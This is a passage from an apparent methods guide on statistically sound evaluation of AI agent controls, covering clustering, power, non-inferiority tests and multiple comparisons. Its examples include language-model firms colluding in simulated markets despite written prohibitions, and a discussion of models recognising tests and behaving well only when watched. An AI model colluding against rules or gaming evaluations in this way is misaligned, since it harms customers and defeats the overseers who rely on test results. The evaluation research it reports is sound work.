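More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. If the total number of runs, n × T, is fixed, the second term is the same however a team divides them, so the team should use as many different tasks as it can. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example with 400 runs and five times as much variance between tasks as within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

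The same paper measured how alike repeated runs of real agents are. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. That level has 26 questions, each run 64 times, and GPT-5 answered correctly in 44.2% of the 1,664 runs. The paper's basic formula for a confidence interval divides by the total number of runs, which would give a standard error of 1.2 points. That is too small for a claim about other questions of this kind. With 64 runs per question and a ρ of 0.63, the design effect is about 41, so the standard error is closer to 7.8 points.

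Extra runs are still the right choice when the claim is only about the tasks in the test, or when the team has run out of tasks. They also help when an agent's results vary widely between runs. In one set of agent tests, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 53.9% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration.

A few repeats are worth having in any study, because one run per task can't show how much of the variation is due to chance. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests repeating only some of the tasks. With 880 tasks and a budget of 1,100 runs, it would run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. In the invented example, rerunning both conditions on 50 random tasks would show how often an unchanged agent gets different results on the same task. That would help explain the three tasks on which only the governed run broke a rule.

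Repeating questions soon becomes an inefficient way to reduce error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* compared a plan that asked every question three times with one that spent the same budget on more questions and then on different prompt wordings. The plan with repeats produced an estimate with 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

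Whatever the design, the simplest valid analysis is to average each task's runs within each condition, then subtract one condition's average from the other's to get one difference per task. If tasks share templates, researchers can then average these differences within each template to get one difference per template.

### When agents interact

The examples so far involve agents that work alone. When agents interact, each one's actions change what the others see and do next. The agents and their successive actions are then not independent, so each run of the whole simulated market or society counts as one observation.

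In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a sanction scheme in simulated markets. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. Every round they choose how much of each to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises, which makes this a Cournot market. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see past quantities, prices and profits, and they keep notes on their plans. They can collude by dividing the market so that each specialises in one product and can charge almost as much as a monopolist. In the earlier experiment that this one replicates, LLM firms did this without being told to collude.

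The study compared three regimes:

- In the ungoverned regime, the firms simply try to maximise their profits.
- In the prompt-only regime, their instructions also forbid collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, but nothing enforces this.
- In the enforced regime, a program checks public market data for signs of collusion. It issues warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and in persistent cases suspends a firm for several rounds. Firms can regain good standing by competing again. The program never changes the quantities they choose.

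The main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). It depends on how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each product. Both measures are compared with their levels at the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. For example, a run counts as severe if a firm's specialisation is more than 150% above its equilibrium level.

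There were 90 runs per regime. The mean tier fell from 3.10 in the ungoverned regime to 1.82 in the enforced one, and severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50%) to 5 (5.6%). The prompt-only regime, with a mean tier of 3.02, barely differed from the ungoverned one. In the enforced regime, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The program checked for much the same specialisation and dominance that the tier measures, so the fall mainly shows that firms responded to the penalties and doesn't by itself show that customers paid less.

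If each market ran for 50 rounds, as in the earlier experiment, a careless analyst could count two firms' choices in every round and claim 9,000 observations per regime. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues correctly count each market as one. But the 90 markets are not 90 unrelated observations either. They come from six configurations, with 15 runs of each per regime:

| Models running the two firms | Ungoverned tier | Enforced tier | Fall |
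|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast (both) | 3.20 | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini (both) | 2.93 | 2.07 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (both) | 2.80 | 1.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 1.93 | 1.20 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 1.60 | 1.33 |

### Two p-values for one experiment

In the paper, a t-test that treats the runs as independent gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, while a permutation test on the same data that treats each configuration as one observation gives 0.03125.

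The permutation test swaps the regime labels within each configuration. Of the 64 (2⁶) possible combinations, only two are as extreme as the real result, one with all six tiers falling and one with all six rising, so the p-value is 2/64. This is the smallest two-sided p-value that six pairs can produce, so it would have been the same if collusion had vanished entirely or if every configuration had improved by only a hundredth of a tier.

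Because the permutation test had already reached its limit, a confidence interval is more informative. The six falls average 1.28 tiers, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Since six numbers give only a rough idea of their own spread, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96:

95% confidence interval = 1.28 ± 2.57 × 0.38 ÷ √6 = 0.9 to 1.7 tiers

A t-test on the falls in the six configurations gives a p-value of about 0.0004. The test assumes that the falls would follow a bell curve if there were many more configurations, and six are too few to check this.

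The two analyses in the paper broadly agree, even though their p-values differ by a factor of several trillion. An interval based on the 90 runs per regime goes from 1.0 to 1.6 tiers, only slightly narrower than the interval based on the six configurations. With 15 runs per configuration in each regime, the falls vary between configurations about as much as chance would produce, so there's no clear sign that enforcement works better on some configurations than on others. If it had worked very well on three configurations and failed on the rest, the run-level interval would have been far too narrow.

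The six configurations are not fully independent, because they combine only three models and each model appears in three configurations. If GPT-5 Mini is unusually sensitive to fines, for example, that could affect half the table. A stricter analysis would use only the three markets in which both firms run on the same model. Their falls of 1.67, 0.86 and 0.87 tiers give an interval from −0.02 to 2.29. This interval is too pessimistic as a summary of the experiment, because it discards half the data and the multiplier for three observations is 4.30, but it does show that results from three models are weak evidence about a fourth.

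The analyses support claims of different breadth:

| Unit of analysis | 95% interval for the fall in tier | What one can generalise to |
|---|---|---|
| 90 runs per regime | 1.0 to 1.6 | More runs of the same six configurations |
| Six configurations | 0.9 to 1.7 | Similar configurations, if these six resemble independent draws |
| Three single-model markets | −0.02 to 2.29 | Other models, if these three resemble random draws |

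The run-level analysis strongly supports its narrow claim. The other two analyses depend on an assumption about how the models were chosen, and researchers normally choose models because they are popular, cheap or available. None of the three covers other kinds of market, because every run used the same market, with two firms and two products.

### Mixed and hierarchical models

Averaging within clusters works well for a simple design, but many studies have several kinds of cluster at once. Each of Abdullah X's episodes, for example, resembles others with the same scenario and also others with the same model. A mixed model, the kind that NIST's AI 800-3 report uses, can handle all of this in a single analysis. For the invented example, it might be:

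log-odds of a violation = average + effect of the control + how tempting the template is + how the template changes the control's effect

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Adding terms on this scale never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. The average and the effect of the control are "fixed effects", quantities the researchers want to estimate for their own sake. The two template terms are "random effects". The model treats the 40 templates as draws from a population, usually a bell curve, and estimates how widely that population varies. The last term is easy to forget, but without it the model assumes the control shifts the log-odds equally on every template, and the error bars can be too small again.

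Choosing which effects to treat as random means choosing what the results should generalise to. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats test items and prompt wordings as random because its claims are meant to cover items and wordings beyond those tested. It treats models and temperatures as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. In its applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

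When clusters sit inside larger clusters, such as runs within tasks within subject areas, statisticians can use a hierarchical, or multilevel, model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has released software for fitting these models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) explains the approach, which is Bayesian. Its main attraction is "partial pooling", which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it furthest for groups with little data. If an agent breaks a rule in both of its only two runs on a task, the estimated rate for that task will fall between 100% and the rate on similar tasks. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

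In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two areas, with a much wider interval. That estimate is sensible if the two areas matter equally, but weighting them equally is a choice of estimand, which a team could make without a hierarchical model.

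The model must also use just two subject areas to estimate how much performance varies between areas. The prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between areas is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, yet the two scores are about 1.8 apart. This barely affects the estimates for coding and reasoning, because each is based on more than a thousand questions, but a prediction for a third area would depend heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues argue that priors at least make assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them, but this helps only if readers examine the priors.

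Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky. They accept equivalence if the narrower credible interval lies inside the wider one. A model tested on five questions would have such a wide interval that it could count as equivalent to almost any other model.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, whose methods are now part of the HiBayES software, compares hierarchical models with simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also makes estimates stable.

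Bowyer and colleagues tested the accuracy of the intervals by extending their simulations to clustered data. In small samples, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, while the intervals from a Bayesian model with clusters contained the true value about as often as they should. This was close to a best case for the Bayesian model, however, because the researchers generated the data from the distributions it assumed, and the distributions behind real data are unknown.

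All these methods assume that the clusters are independent and resemble random draws from the population the claim is about. They also need enough clusters to estimate how much results vary between clusters. A thousand more runs of the same three models won't make up for having too few clusters, and neither will a more elaborate statistical model. With only three models, it is often better to treat them as fixed, report the control's effect on each one, and limit the claim to those three.

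## Sample size, power and results that show no difference

A team can count its independent observations correctly and still have too few to answer its question. Before the study starts, it can check this by calculating how often a study of the planned size would detect the effect it is looking for.

### Two kinds of error

Neyman and Pearson's method limits two kinds of mistake: false positives (type I errors), in which a useless control gets a significant result, and false negatives (type II errors), in which a working control doesn't. The 0.05 threshold keeps false positives to about 5%. The rate of false negatives depends on how large the true effect is, how noisy the data are and how many tasks there are.

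Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. With 80% power, the usual target, the study will miss that effect one time in five. A study has more power to detect larger effects. With 200 separate tasks per condition, a team has a 56% chance of detecting a fall in violations from 12% to 6%, but about a 16% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 9%. If both conditions use the same 200 tasks and their results differ as often as in the invented example, the chance of detecting the larger fall rises to about 82%.

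### How many tasks a comparison needs

Call the true violation rates p₁ without the control and p₂ with it, and the reduction d. With n separate tasks per condition, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

The result is significant if the estimated reduction is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Estimates from repeated studies follow a bell curve centred on d, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The study therefore has 80% power when that point sits exactly at the threshold for significance:

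d − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, so d = 2.80 × SE

Substituting the formula for SE and solving for n gives:

n per condition = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

To detect a fall from 12% to 6%, a team needs 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.06², or 354 tasks per condition. (The 7.85 comes from squaring 2.80 before rounding it.)

For a paired design, the quantity in square brackets becomes the share of tasks on which the two conditions disagree, minus d². They disagree on 9% of tasks in the invented example, so the team needs 7.85 × (0.09 − 0.0036) ÷ 0.06², or 189 pairs. That is 378 runs instead of 708. But nobody knows the rate of disagreement in advance. With the same two violation rates, the team could need as few as 123 pairs, if every task that goes wrong with the control also goes wrong without it, or as many as 385, if no task goes wrong in both conditions. A small pilot study can narrow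 this range.

Rare harms are much more expensive to study:

| Violation rate without → with the control | Tasks per condition | Violations expected in total |
|---|---|---|
| 12% → 6% | 354 | 64 |
| 1% → 0.5% | about 4,670 | 70 |
| 0.1% → 0.05% | about 47,000 | 71 |

The control halves violations in every row, and the team needs to see nearly the same number of violations each time, but this takes more tasks when violations are rarer. At $1 a run, the study in the top row would cost about $700 and the one in the bottom row about $94,000. Detecting the effect of a weaker control also takes a larger study, because d is squared in the formula. Detecting a fall from 12% to 9% takes 1,636 tasks per condition, more than four times as many as a fall to 6%.

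A team can run fewer tasks if it chooses ones that tempt the agent more. If violations occur on 1% of ordinary tasks and 12% of tempting ones, and the control halves both rates, the team can detect the effect with 354 tempting tasks per condition instead of 4,670 ordinary ones. But this measures the effect only on tempting tasks, and the team would have to assume that the control also halves violations on ordinary ones.

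Clustering multiplies the required sample size by the design effect. If each task template has five variants and the design effect is 2.2, the requirement rises from 189 pairs to about 415, or 83 templates.

Researchers who use an existing benchmark usually can't add tasks, but they can calculate the smallest difference it can reliably detect. Miller recommends doing this before running a test. The smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 2.80 standard errors. In Miller's invented comparison of two models, the standard error of the paired difference is 2.1 percentage points on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, and 0.7 points on MATH, which has 5,000. HumanEval can therefore reliably detect differences of about 6 points, and MATH differences of about 2. If the models differed by 3 points on both, a comparison on HumanEval would probably not find a significant difference.

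### Small studies exaggerate the effects they find

Low power has a less obvious cost. When a small study does find a significant effect, its estimate is usually too large.

Suppose a control reduces violations from 12% to 9%, and many teams test it on 200 separate tasks per condition. The standard error is about 3.1 points, so a team needs to see a reduction of about 6 points, twice the true one, to get a significant result. Any team that reports success must therefore have overestimated the effect. Larger studies have less of this problem:

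| Tasks per condition | Power | Average reduction among teams that find a significant one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 7.6 points |
| 500 | 34% | 5.1 points |
| 1,636 | 80% | 3.4 points |

The true reduction is 3 points in every row. No team has done anything wrong, and the average over all the teams would be right. The exaggeration comes from looking only at the significant results, which are all readers see if journals and companies leave out the rest.

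The error can then spread to later studies. A team that uses the reported 7.6-point reduction to plan a replication will calculate that it needs about 200 tasks per condition. Its study will have the same 16% power as the original, so it will probably find no significant difference, and people may conclude that the control has stopped working or never worked.

Low power also means that a larger share of the significant results are false. Suppose AI companies test 1,000 controls, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing. By chance, about 22 of the 900 will show a significant reduction in violations. With 80% power, 80 of the working controls will too, and nearly four in five of the apparent successes will be real. With 16% power, only 16 of the working controls will, and most of the apparent successes will be false.

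### "No significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A non-significant result can mean that the control has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The p-value isn't enough to tell which is true, but a confidence interval often is, because it shows the range of effect sizes compatible with the data.

In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the prompt-only regime forbade collusion without enforcing the rule. Severe collusion occurred in 40 of 90 prompt-only runs (44.4%), compared with 45 of 90 ungoverned runs (50%). The abstract fairly concludes that the written rule gave no reliable improvement. It also says this illustrates that "declarative prohibitions do not bind under optimisation pressure", which is a much stronger claim.

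The main results table tests each of these two regimes against enforcement but doesn't test them against each other. The counts are enough to do so. Treating the runs as independent:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 90 + 0.444 × 0.556 ÷ 90) = 7.4 percentage points

95% confidence interval = 5.6 ± 14.6 = a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 9 points

The p-value is about 0.46, so the data are compatible with the written rule preventing two in five cases of severe collusion, and also with it making severe collusion more common. With 90 runs per regime, the experiment had 80% power only for reductions of about 20 percentage points or more. Detecting a true reduction of 5.6 percentage points, the size observed, with the same power would take about 1,260 runs per regime.

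The researchers had predicted that written prohibitions would not materially reduce collusion. A prediction of no effect is easy to confirm with a small study, because having fewer runs makes any difference less likely to be statistically significant. A claim of no effect therefore needs a different test from a claim of an effect.

The effect of the written rule may also differ between models, which the average would not show. With the rule, the mean collusion tier fell in four of the six configurations and rose in two. It fell by 0.80 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms and rose by 0.67 when GPT-5 Mini did. It would be important to know if the rule reduced collusion with one model and increased it with another, but each configuration had only 15 runs in each regime, and chance could easily produce most of this variation.

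The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that the written rule worked much less well than enforcement. Severe collusion was 39 points lower with enforcement than with the written rule alone, and the mean tier was lower in all six configurations. Someone choosing between the two for a market like this one should choose enforcement. But the experiment doesn't establish whether written rules can restrain agents at all. In Abdullah X's experiment with confidential files, a detailed written rule eliminated violations.

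### Showing that a control does not make an agent less useful

People who build governance controls often want to show that violations fell and that the agent can still do its job. The second claim is a null result. They commonly support it by reporting that task success did not differ significantly with and without the controls, but a test with too few tasks can miss a real drop.

Suppose the ungoverned agent in the invented example completes 160 of 200 tasks (80%) and the governed agent completes 154 (77%). An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.47, but the 95% confidence interval for the control's effect runs from a gain of 5 percentage points to a loss of 11. A company that installed the control because the test showed "no significant loss" might therefore have an agent that fails about 11 more tasks in every 100.

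A non-inferiority test is designed for this situation. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss of usefulness they would accept. The null hypothesis is that the control causes a loss at least as large as the margin, and the control passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the control in the example fails, because a loss of 11 points is still possible. Failing means that the team hasn't ruled out an unacceptable loss, not that the control causes one.

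Under this test, a small study no longer has an advantage, because a wide interval makes it harder to pass. The sample-size formula is the same as before, except that the distance to detect is now the gap between the true loss and the margin:

n per condition = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (margin − true loss)²

If the control has no effect on task success and the true rate is 80%, a 5-point margin requires 7.85 × 0.32 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,005 tasks per condition. If the control lowers success by 3 points, as the data suggest, the true difference is only 2 points from the margin, and the team needs about 6,600 tasks per condition. With a paired design, about 470 pairs would be enough if there is no true loss and the two conditions give different results on 15% of tasks.

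The team must choose the margin before it sees the data. Otherwise it could see that the interval ends at 11 points and set the margin at 12 so that the control passes. The right margin depends on what the control achieves. A company might accept a 5-point loss from a control that halves serious violations, but not from one that only improves the wording of log entries. The company should also track the total loss across controls. If it adds five controls and compares each one with the agent as it was just before that control was added, all five could pass with a 5-point margin while task success falls from 80% to nearly 55%.

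An equivalence test is similar, but it has a margin in both directions. It suits a control that should leave something unchanged, such as a logger that records an agent's actions and isn't supposed to influence them. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, usually at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins.

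Whether the prompt-only regime counts as equivalent to having no rule depends on the outcome and the margin. If a change of half a tier in either direction is too small to matter, the written rule would just pass, because the mean tier fell by 0.08 and the 90% interval based on the six configurations runs from a rise of 0.31 to a fall of 0.47. This is better evidence of a negligible effect than a non-significant p-value. But the half-tier margin was chosen after the results were known, and a 20-point reduction in severe collusion would still matter to most regulators.

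### A non-inferiority trial of AI in breast screening

Medical researchers have used non-inferiority tests for decades, and they now apply them to AI systems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system decided whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two and helped them spot cancers. This reduced the radiologists' workload, so the AI would be worth using even if it didn't find more cancers, as long as it didn't miss many more.

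The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the rate with AI could be at most 1.2 times the standard rate.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
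| 95% confidence interval | 1.23 to 1.92 | 1.42 to 2.15 |

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening was non-inferior because the upper limit of the interval was below the margin of 1.20. It was not significantly better, since the interval includes 1 and the p-value for a difference was 0.41. The interval is much more informative than the p-value alone because it shows that an increase of more than 18% is hard to reconcile with the data.

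Even this large trial passed narrowly, because interval cancers are rare. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other, so the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. With so few cancers, the upper end of the interval is about a third higher than the ratio. If the two groups had had identical rates, the interval would have reached about 1.35 and the trial would have failed. A trial with this margin would need roughly 270,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of passing when AI makes no difference.

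The margin is small in absolute terms, since a 20% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. Researchers who study a similarly rare harm from AI agents will also have to choose between a very large study and a margin that allows a large relative increase.

The trial also reported, as a secondary result, that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were equally common among women without cancer.

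### Null results from insensitive tests

A large sample does not correct for a scorer that makes differences look smaller than they are. Suppose a control reduces an agent's true success rate from 80% to 70%, but the scorer's verdict is no better than a coin toss on half of the tasks. The measured rates will be 65% and 60%, so the 10-point loss will look like 5 points. With enough tasks, the control would pass a non-inferiority test with a 7-point margin, even though the true loss is larger than that. Poor scoring can therefore lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that a control does no damage, although it usually makes it harder to show that a control works.

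This problem is most serious when a company argues that its AI is safe because its tests found nothing alarming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that the company's models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It bases this partly on the claim that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the results of the company's alignment assessment. The strength of that claim depends on the assessment's equivalent of power, which is how likely it was to find such misalignment if it existed.

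A clean result provides little reassurance if the assessment would usually miss the problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and then runs an assessment that never raises a false alarm. If the assessment would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%, but if it would catch one only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8%.

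More tests won't necessarily fix this. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may be able to recognise tests more often than it believes. A model with this evaluation awareness might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. In that case, ten thousand tests that it recognises would provide little more evidence than ten. METR (2026) raised this concern in March when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with that report was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic argument, about the risk from AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered the report's evidence inadequate to show it.

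METR reached a similar verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and it judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the methods itself. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as the models improve.

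## Many metrics, many comparisons and early stopping

When a control has no effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive one time in 20, and most studies run more than one test. Across 20 independent tests of such a control, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Some false positives would make the control look harmful, but the chance of at least one false improvement is still 40%.

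Comparisons add up quickly. In their banking study, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González used eight metrics and four sets of cases, one ordinary and three made harder in different ways, such as by removing information. That allows 32 comparisons between the written policy and the software controls, and testing three models instead of one would have allowed 96. The paper reports 23 of the 32 and gives p-values for ten. Seven of the ten are significant after a correction for multiple testing, but the 73% fall in vacuous deferrals is not (p = 0.162).

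### Three corrections

Suppose the team in the invented example recorded five outcomes, and violations, with McNemar's p-value of 0.0075, were only the first. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with the cut-off that each of three methods would apply:

| Outcome | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 0.0075 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
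| Leaks of personal data | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Severity of the worst action | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Unapproved spending | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Customer complaints | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Significant outcomes** | 4 (uncorrected) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with five tests the threshold for each is 0.01. The chance of at least one false positive can't be more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 5 × 0.01, or 0.05.

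Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Here it stops at severity. The cut-offs can loosen because, once the first result passes, either it is real and only four tests could still produce a false positive, or it is a false positive and a second one wouldn't change the number of studies with at least one.

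The Bonferroni and Holm methods both control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of any false positive among the tests. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) points out that they do so however the tests are correlated. Holm's method never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, though the gain can be small. Of the 2,496 tests in that paper, 1,798 were significant without correction, 1,400 with Holm and 1,347 with Bonferroni.

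The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a cut-off of 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It finds the largest p-value that meets its cut-off, and declares that result and every result ranked before it significant. This controls the false discovery rate, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The method suits a team screening 200 possible rules to decide which deserve a second test. A company about to rely on one control has more reason to limit the chance of any false positive.

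The Benjamini-Hochberg method can also let a team make one metric significant by adding others that the control is certain to improve. Suppose the control is a gate, and the team adds five counts of actions that the gate blocks by construction, all with p-values near zero. Unapproved spending now ranks ninth of ten, so its cut-off rises from 0.04 to 0.045 and it becomes significant, although the spending data haven't changed.

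Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of runs a study needs. To keep 80% power with Bonferroni's cut-off for five tests, the team would need 281 pairs of runs instead of 189. For 40 tests, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts the increase at a factor of about 2.1.

Researchers therefore have to decide which tests to correct together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support, which is a sensible rule. If a team will call the control a success when any of five outcomes improves, it should correct for all five. If it will call the control a success only when violations fall and task success also passes a non-inferiority test, it needs no correction, because it can make a false claim only if both tests pass.

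Correcting too many comparisons as one group can make it impossible for any of them to reach significance. *EARS-Info* (2026), a study of robots exploring eight cities, has one main comparison and corrects 1,739 secondary ones as a single group. With eight cities, its main test can't give a p-value below 0.0078, while Holm's first cut-off for 1,739 tests is about 0.00003. If the secondary comparisons used the same test, none could be significant after correction, however large the effect. The paper labels these comparisons exploratory and acknowledges that the correction limits statistical power.

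### Correlated comparisons

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods guard against the worst case, in which false positives never coincide. Real comparisons often overlap, so their false positives can coincide. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Six independent tests, one for each pair of models, would have a 26% chance of at least one false positive. The simulated rate was 19%, because each model appears in three of the pairs. Bonferroni's correction lowered it to 4%. In real data from six small models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

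If the five outcomes in the table were almost copies of one another, they would amount to a single test, yet Bonferroni's method would still divide by five. The Romano-Wolf procedure avoids this by estimating the overlap from the data:

1. Shift the results so that no comparison has a true difference.
2. Resample the tasks thousands of times, keeping all the results for a task together, and record the largest test statistic each time.
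3. Use the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed as the cut-off.
4. Set aside the comparisons that pass, and repeat with the rest.

This is a good choice when many systems attempt the same tasks or many metrics come from the same runs. Arawjo recommends it for AI evaluations with at least 30 items, because it is unstable with fewer.

Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix a bad confidence interval. Arawjo shows this with a story about a student building an app for practising job interviews. The student writes eight prompts for a small model that sorts users' messages into categories, and tests them on 20 messages. The data for the story are real results on 120 customer-support tickets. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 tickets and compared the conclusions with the results for all 120. A student who picked the prompt with the highest score would choose a worse one 43% of the time.

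Eight prompts make 28 pairs. Arawjo applied the Šidák correction, which is almost the same as Bonferroni's, to widen the intervals so that all 28 should contain the true differences 95% of the time. With bootstrap intervals, which are too narrow in samples this small, at least one of the 28 still missed the true difference about 90% of the time. With Bonett-Price intervals, this happened only 0.6% of the time.

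However, these intervals ruled out the worst prompt in just 3% of draws, so 20 items are far too few for 28 comparisons. With 80 items, they ruled it out in 97% of draws, along with about two of the other seven prompts, and never ruled out the best one. The student would still have about five prompts to choose from on cost or speed.

### Choices made after seeing the data

If a team tests a useless control on five independent outcomes and writes up only the one with the lowest p-value, it has a 23% chance of a false positive, even though its paper reports a single test. Teams can be selective in the same way when they decide what counts as a "severe" violation or which kinds of task to analyse separately.

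Researchers can reduce the damage by also reporting the results for alternative choices. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González counted a deferral as vacuous if it scored below 0.3 on either of two scales, and they report that the results are the same for any threshold from 0.2 to 0.4.

They were less strict with one of their hypotheses. They predicted that the advantage of software controls would widen both when cases lacked information and when cases fell close to a decision threshold. The advantage, measured on a 0-to-1 score for how informative the deferrals were, grew from 0.47 to 0.57 when information was missing but shrank to 0.35 near the thresholds. They counted the prediction as supported, citing only the first of these results.

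Tuning a control on the tasks later used to test it is another form of selection. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of a rule on the same 200 tasks, and none has any effect. If reruns of an unchanged agent disagree on 9% of tasks, as the two conditions did in the invented example, the best wording will appear to lower violations from 12% to about 9%. On new tasks the rate would return to 12%.

The team can avoid this by setting aside the test tasks at random before writing the rule. If the tasks are variants of templates, all variants of a template should go in the same set. Otherwise, the team will be testing the rule on near-copies of the tasks it was tuned on. Arawjo gives the same advice for LLM judges, and considers it tuning even to adjust the judge's prompt after reading a few disagreements.

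### Stopping when the result turns significant

A team that pays for every run can save money by stopping once the results are clear, but each look at the p-value adds another chance of a false positive. If a control has no effect and the team checks after every 20 tasks, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, it has about a 19% chance of wrongly concluding by 200 tasks that the control helps or harms. This is lower than the 40% chance for ten independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data.

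With no limit on the number of tasks, a false positive is practically certain. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) calls this sampling "to a foregone conclusion". *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which concerns online experiments, tested a more careful policy of stopping only when the result was significant and a sample-size calculator also showed that the sample was large enough. With 10,000 observations, the false positive rate was still more than double the intended 5%.

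*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that people routinely stop AI evaluations early because of budget limits, interim results or a provider withdrawing a model. Only some of these reasons cause bias. If the money runs out at task 140 regardless of the results, an ordinary significance test on those 140 tasks is valid.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes the standard view. It argues that the error rate is a property of the test the researchers report, at its final sample size, and that hiding earlier looks at the data biases their theoretical conclusions but not the test. This definition is coherent, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know how often teams who work this way announce a success when there is none.

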